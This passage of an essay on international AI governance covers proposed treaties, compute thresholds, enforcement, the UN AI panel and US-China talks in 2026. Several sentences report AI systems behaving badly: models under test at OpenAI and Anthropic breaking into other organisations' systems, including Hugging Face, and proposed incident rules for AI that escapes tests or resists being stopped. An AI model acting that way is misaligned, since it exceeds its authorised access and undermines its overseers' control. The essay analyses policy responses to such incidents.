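### Secret projects and cheaper training

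Sixteen H100 chips working at a realistic rate would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size is therefore not much use for training a banned model, but 1,000 hidden chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

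Cheating would also get easier every year. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and on past trends the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could train it in a week. A single invention can speed up the decline. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, provided about two years' worth of progress.

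This is why the treaty bans research, and the ban is its hardest part to enforce. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview. But a few people with ordinary computers may be enough to develop a new training method. American law offers a loose precedent. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Governments could also control uranium if atomic secrecy failed.

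Scher and his colleagues wrote with the models of mid-2025 in mind, when running an existing model did not obviously bring superintelligence closer. If models can do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask the models to do, which is far more intrusive than checking that nobody is training a new one. METR has already said that Anthropic's July 2026 models may have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

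In 2026, leaders and staff at AI laboratories also issued a statement on pacing automated AI research. Their concern deserves attention because they can see how much of that research AI already does. But the statement does not bind competitors, and a company that slowed down alone would have the same problem as a country that did.

### How much power the treaty would create

For most members, this would be full supranational control. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could amend the treaty for all members, so Brazil or Japan could be bound by a limit it had never approved. The two founders would give up much less, because the council could act only if all its members agreed. The head of its technical body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

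The founders' vetoes also cover inspections. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, a special inspection would need the whole council's approval, including China's. Baruch fought in 1946 to remove this kind of protection. Scher and his colleagues keep it, presumably because neither government would sign without it. They rely on each side's satellites, spies and informants to detect the other's violations. That may be realistic, but it makes the treaty weakest in the United States and China, where a violation would matter most.

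The council would still be far from a world government, with no army of its own and no say over schools, taxes or trade in anything except chips and the machines that make them. But it would be more than a narrow inspectorate, because governments would monitor scientists who had broken no law. Scher and his colleagues admit that rulers could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply works only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which they think developers are not on track to achieve.

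The treaty has no expiry date. Members could lift the restrictions once researchers had shown over years that they could make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and once governments had dealt with misuse. Scher and his colleagues accept that this could take decades. Their conditions partly meet Floyd's demand that emergency measures end with the threat, but the two founders would decide when the conditions had been met.

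### Force against countries that refuse

Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country that stayed out of the treaty. If that country tried to build superintelligence, it would first face sanctions, and then a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters as it left, and members could still attack it later.

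Scher and his colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they interpret to include acting first. Most international lawyers would not interpret it so broadly. Many accept a first strike only against an imminent armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Members can waive their own right to object, but not the rights of a country that never signed.

The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but Russia does, so bombing a data centre there would risk nuclear retaliation. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other could enforce it only by risking a war that people also fear as an existential danger. The evidence of a violation might also be poor,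 as it was in 2003, when governments went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. From outside, a data centre running an existing model for customers can look much like one training a new model.

Someone who thinks superintelligence means near-certain death can reasonably accept these risks. If the chance of death is 1% or 2%, a policy of bombing data centres could easily be more dangerous than superintelligence itself. The weakest-link argument supports binding every country, but it does not show that force is a safe way to do it.

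### A treaty that stops development only after a warning

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Developers could keep building larger models, but public institutes would examine those above a certain computing threshold during training. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the project. The treaty would ideally cover military systems too, and it would work only if both the United States and China joined.

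Lawmakers and campaigners disagree widely about where special rules should begin.

| Operations used in training | Rule, proposal or example |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil |
| 10²² | Monitoring begins in the institute's draft |
| 10²³ | Treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in the institute's draft; certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues |
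| 10²⁵ | European Union's AI law; proposal by the campaign group PauseAI |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ | American reporting rule of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. The figures differ partly because they serve different purposes, and filing a report is much less of a burden than stopping work. They also differ because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous.

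People who disagree about the probability of extinction could still sign the same conditional treaty, because companies would lose only the cost of the tests if AI turned out to be safe. But the treaty would depend on those tests, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher they discuss, points out that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless, but one that does well may also be harmless, since answering questions about biology is not the same as helping an amateur make a weapon. He suggests running a controlled trial to see whether amateurs could make one with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe before going on. If the tests are as limited as the British institute thinks, the choice between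 this rule and one that stops development only when tests show danger could decide whether the treaty ever stops anything.

Another difficulty is deciding whose tests count. Security rules may allow only an American institute to look inside an American model, so China would have to trust that institute's findings, and the United States would have to trust China's findings about Chinese models. A network of institutes would be a supranational authority, though with very narrow powers, if it could order a pause that the developer's government opposed, but not if each institute could pause only its own country's companies.

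### Nuclear-style inspection and health-style reporting

Belfield's proposal starts from national laws on advanced AI and adds an International AI Agency to check that governments apply them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks civil nuclear plants. A second agreement would put pressure on countries by barring those without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar exchange, with reactors and fuel instead of chips, and the ozone treaty's trade ban similarly persuaded countries to join.

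The supply of chips is in one respect easier to control than that of uranium. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. But he wrote in September 2024, when his plans could build on American reporting rules, and Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules four months later. China is also developing its own chip industry, so being cut off from foreign supplies will hurt it less. Belfield concedes that his plans would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

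Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would instead reserve the largest training projects for a single international laboratory. This is the closest AI equivalent of the 1946 plan for atomic energy and would need similar trust. Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt such a laboratory from their own limits.

The least demanding proposal is a set of incident-reporting rules modelled on those for public health. A government would have to tell an international office within, say, 24 hours if an AI system had escaped a test, broken into outside computers or resisted attempts to stop it. The office could question governments about rumours, warn others and publish advice, but it could not order a company to switch anything off. The incidents of summer 2026 are a good argument for such rules. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems, and the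 public learned what had happened mainly from the companies.

Reporting rules would help if smaller failures come first, but they would not stop a system that killed everyone in its first failure. They would also build up a record that sceptical governments might accept as evidence. They need no enforcement against holdouts, because a country gains from other countries' reports even if some refuse to report.

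None of these designs requires a world government. Even the treaty that provides for bombing would have states carry it out. The harder problem is that the designs most likely to be acceptable do the least about a determined government with a secret project.

### The United Nations panel and the Geneva dialogue

The new UN bodies on AI cannot give orders. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members from every region. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel said that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, a problem familiar from climate change. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*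 (2026).

Five days later, governments opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where Guterres called for a global system to govern the technology. Much as with climate bodies, the panel's scientists assess the evidence and governments in the dialogue decide what to do about it. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a group of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose their authority unless they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

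In September the panel published its first study of a single event. Agents that OpenAI was testing had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign of safety. It found that stopping this incident did not ensure that people could keep control of more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

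At the UN, that phrase suggests the Security Council, which could in principle make binding rules on AI as quickly as it did on terrorism in 2001. But the United States and China can each veto such rules, and the obligations that the permanent members wrote in 2001 placed very little burden on them. A resolution to keep dangerous models from private groups might pass for the same reason, but one that limited the United States and China, the two leading developers, would need both to vote for it or abstain.

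### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The American government began 2026 opposed to any global authority over AI. At a summit in India in February, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke on "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Trump had also promised a hands-off approach at home.

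That changed somewhat in the following months. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* (Rozen and Acharya, 2026) describes an administration paying more attention to AI's capabilities and its risks to national security. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cyber defence, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. The order led to a framework under which the government reviews advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily. In September a group of advocacy organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had not published the framework.

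Trump also signed a memorandum in June to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It calls for systems that people can steer and control, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A military that wants controllable AI has some interest in safety research but no obvious reason to want a limit on the AI's capabilities.

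China took a different public position. Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI in Shanghai in July, the same month Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Xi's support makes a wider agreement easier to imagine, but he gave up little by offering it, because a general call for governance does not commit China to opening a data centre to foreign inspectors.

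The US and Chinese governments were still talking about AI. They had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin discussions on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both sides announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

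The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name does not necessarily mean that the two presidents agreed to discuss the danger Scher's treaty addresses. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of eight results from the visit, with the AI agreement seventh.

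Neither announcement explained what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Soon afterwards, an official Chinese response called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as reported in *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

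Three weeks after the summit, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in October that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. In June, the United States had used its export powers to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A joint system to stop dangerous AI from spreading would need laws like these in both countries, but for now each government mainly uses them to protect its own position.

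According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. The two sides met that month in Shenzhen, which hosted that year's APEC summit. By early December neither had accepted a binding limit on AI development.

### Whether fear of extinction moved them

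In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

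The essay came out after the September agreement, so it can't have caused the agreement, though Chinese officials may have held the same view earlier. The essay is good evidence that the party permits the argument, but weaker evidence that the argument guides policy. China's export controls, published a month before, concern technology and trade, and would leave Chinese developers free to build whatever they like at home.

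The American documents focus mainly on cyberattacks and competition. The June order is about defending computer networks and staying ahead. Former officials quoted by Chow also argued from rivalry, defending talks with China as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. The September talks were to cover the risks of advanced models and the tensions caused by competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

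Extinction warnings may still have had an indirect effect. Researchers who feared a loss of control had spent years developing tests for it, and some now advise governments. When models broke into real companies in 2026, officials had an explanation ready, much as health officials had a plan ready when SARS arrived. But the September 2026 agreement doesn't depend on believing in extinction risk, because two governments that worried only about hackers, or about mistaking an AI accident for an attack, would have wanted the same channel.

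### A first step or a substitute

The hopeful case draws on the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August and a first agreement limiting missiles in 1972. Neither side had to trust the other very much or accept a world authority. Officials could likewise learn from a channel for AI incidents whom to call and what information they need, and with repeated use both governments might see that they face some of the same failures.

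However, the same fright had made both leaders want the hotline and the test ban, so the hotline did not produce the ban. Recent experience with China is also less encouraging. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, he and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was worthwhile, but it restricted nothing that either military was known to want. Hotlines can also go unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

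On the pessimistic view, talks like these make a limit less likely. Leaders can point to them when voters or scientists ask for action, and each side can use them to learn how far ahead the other is. A reliable channel might also make racing feel safer, because accidents would seem less likely to start a war. This is plausible, but refusing to talk seems unlikely to bring a treaty closer.

Scher and his colleagues treat talks as a beginning and want far more. They sketch six stages from the present to the safe development of superintelligence. The second stage includes a secure line between American and Chinese officials, confidential yearly reports that cover the most dangerous systems and the locations and capacity of data centres, and advance notice of the largest training projects. The September announcements mention only the secure line, which does not require either country to reveal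 what it is building.
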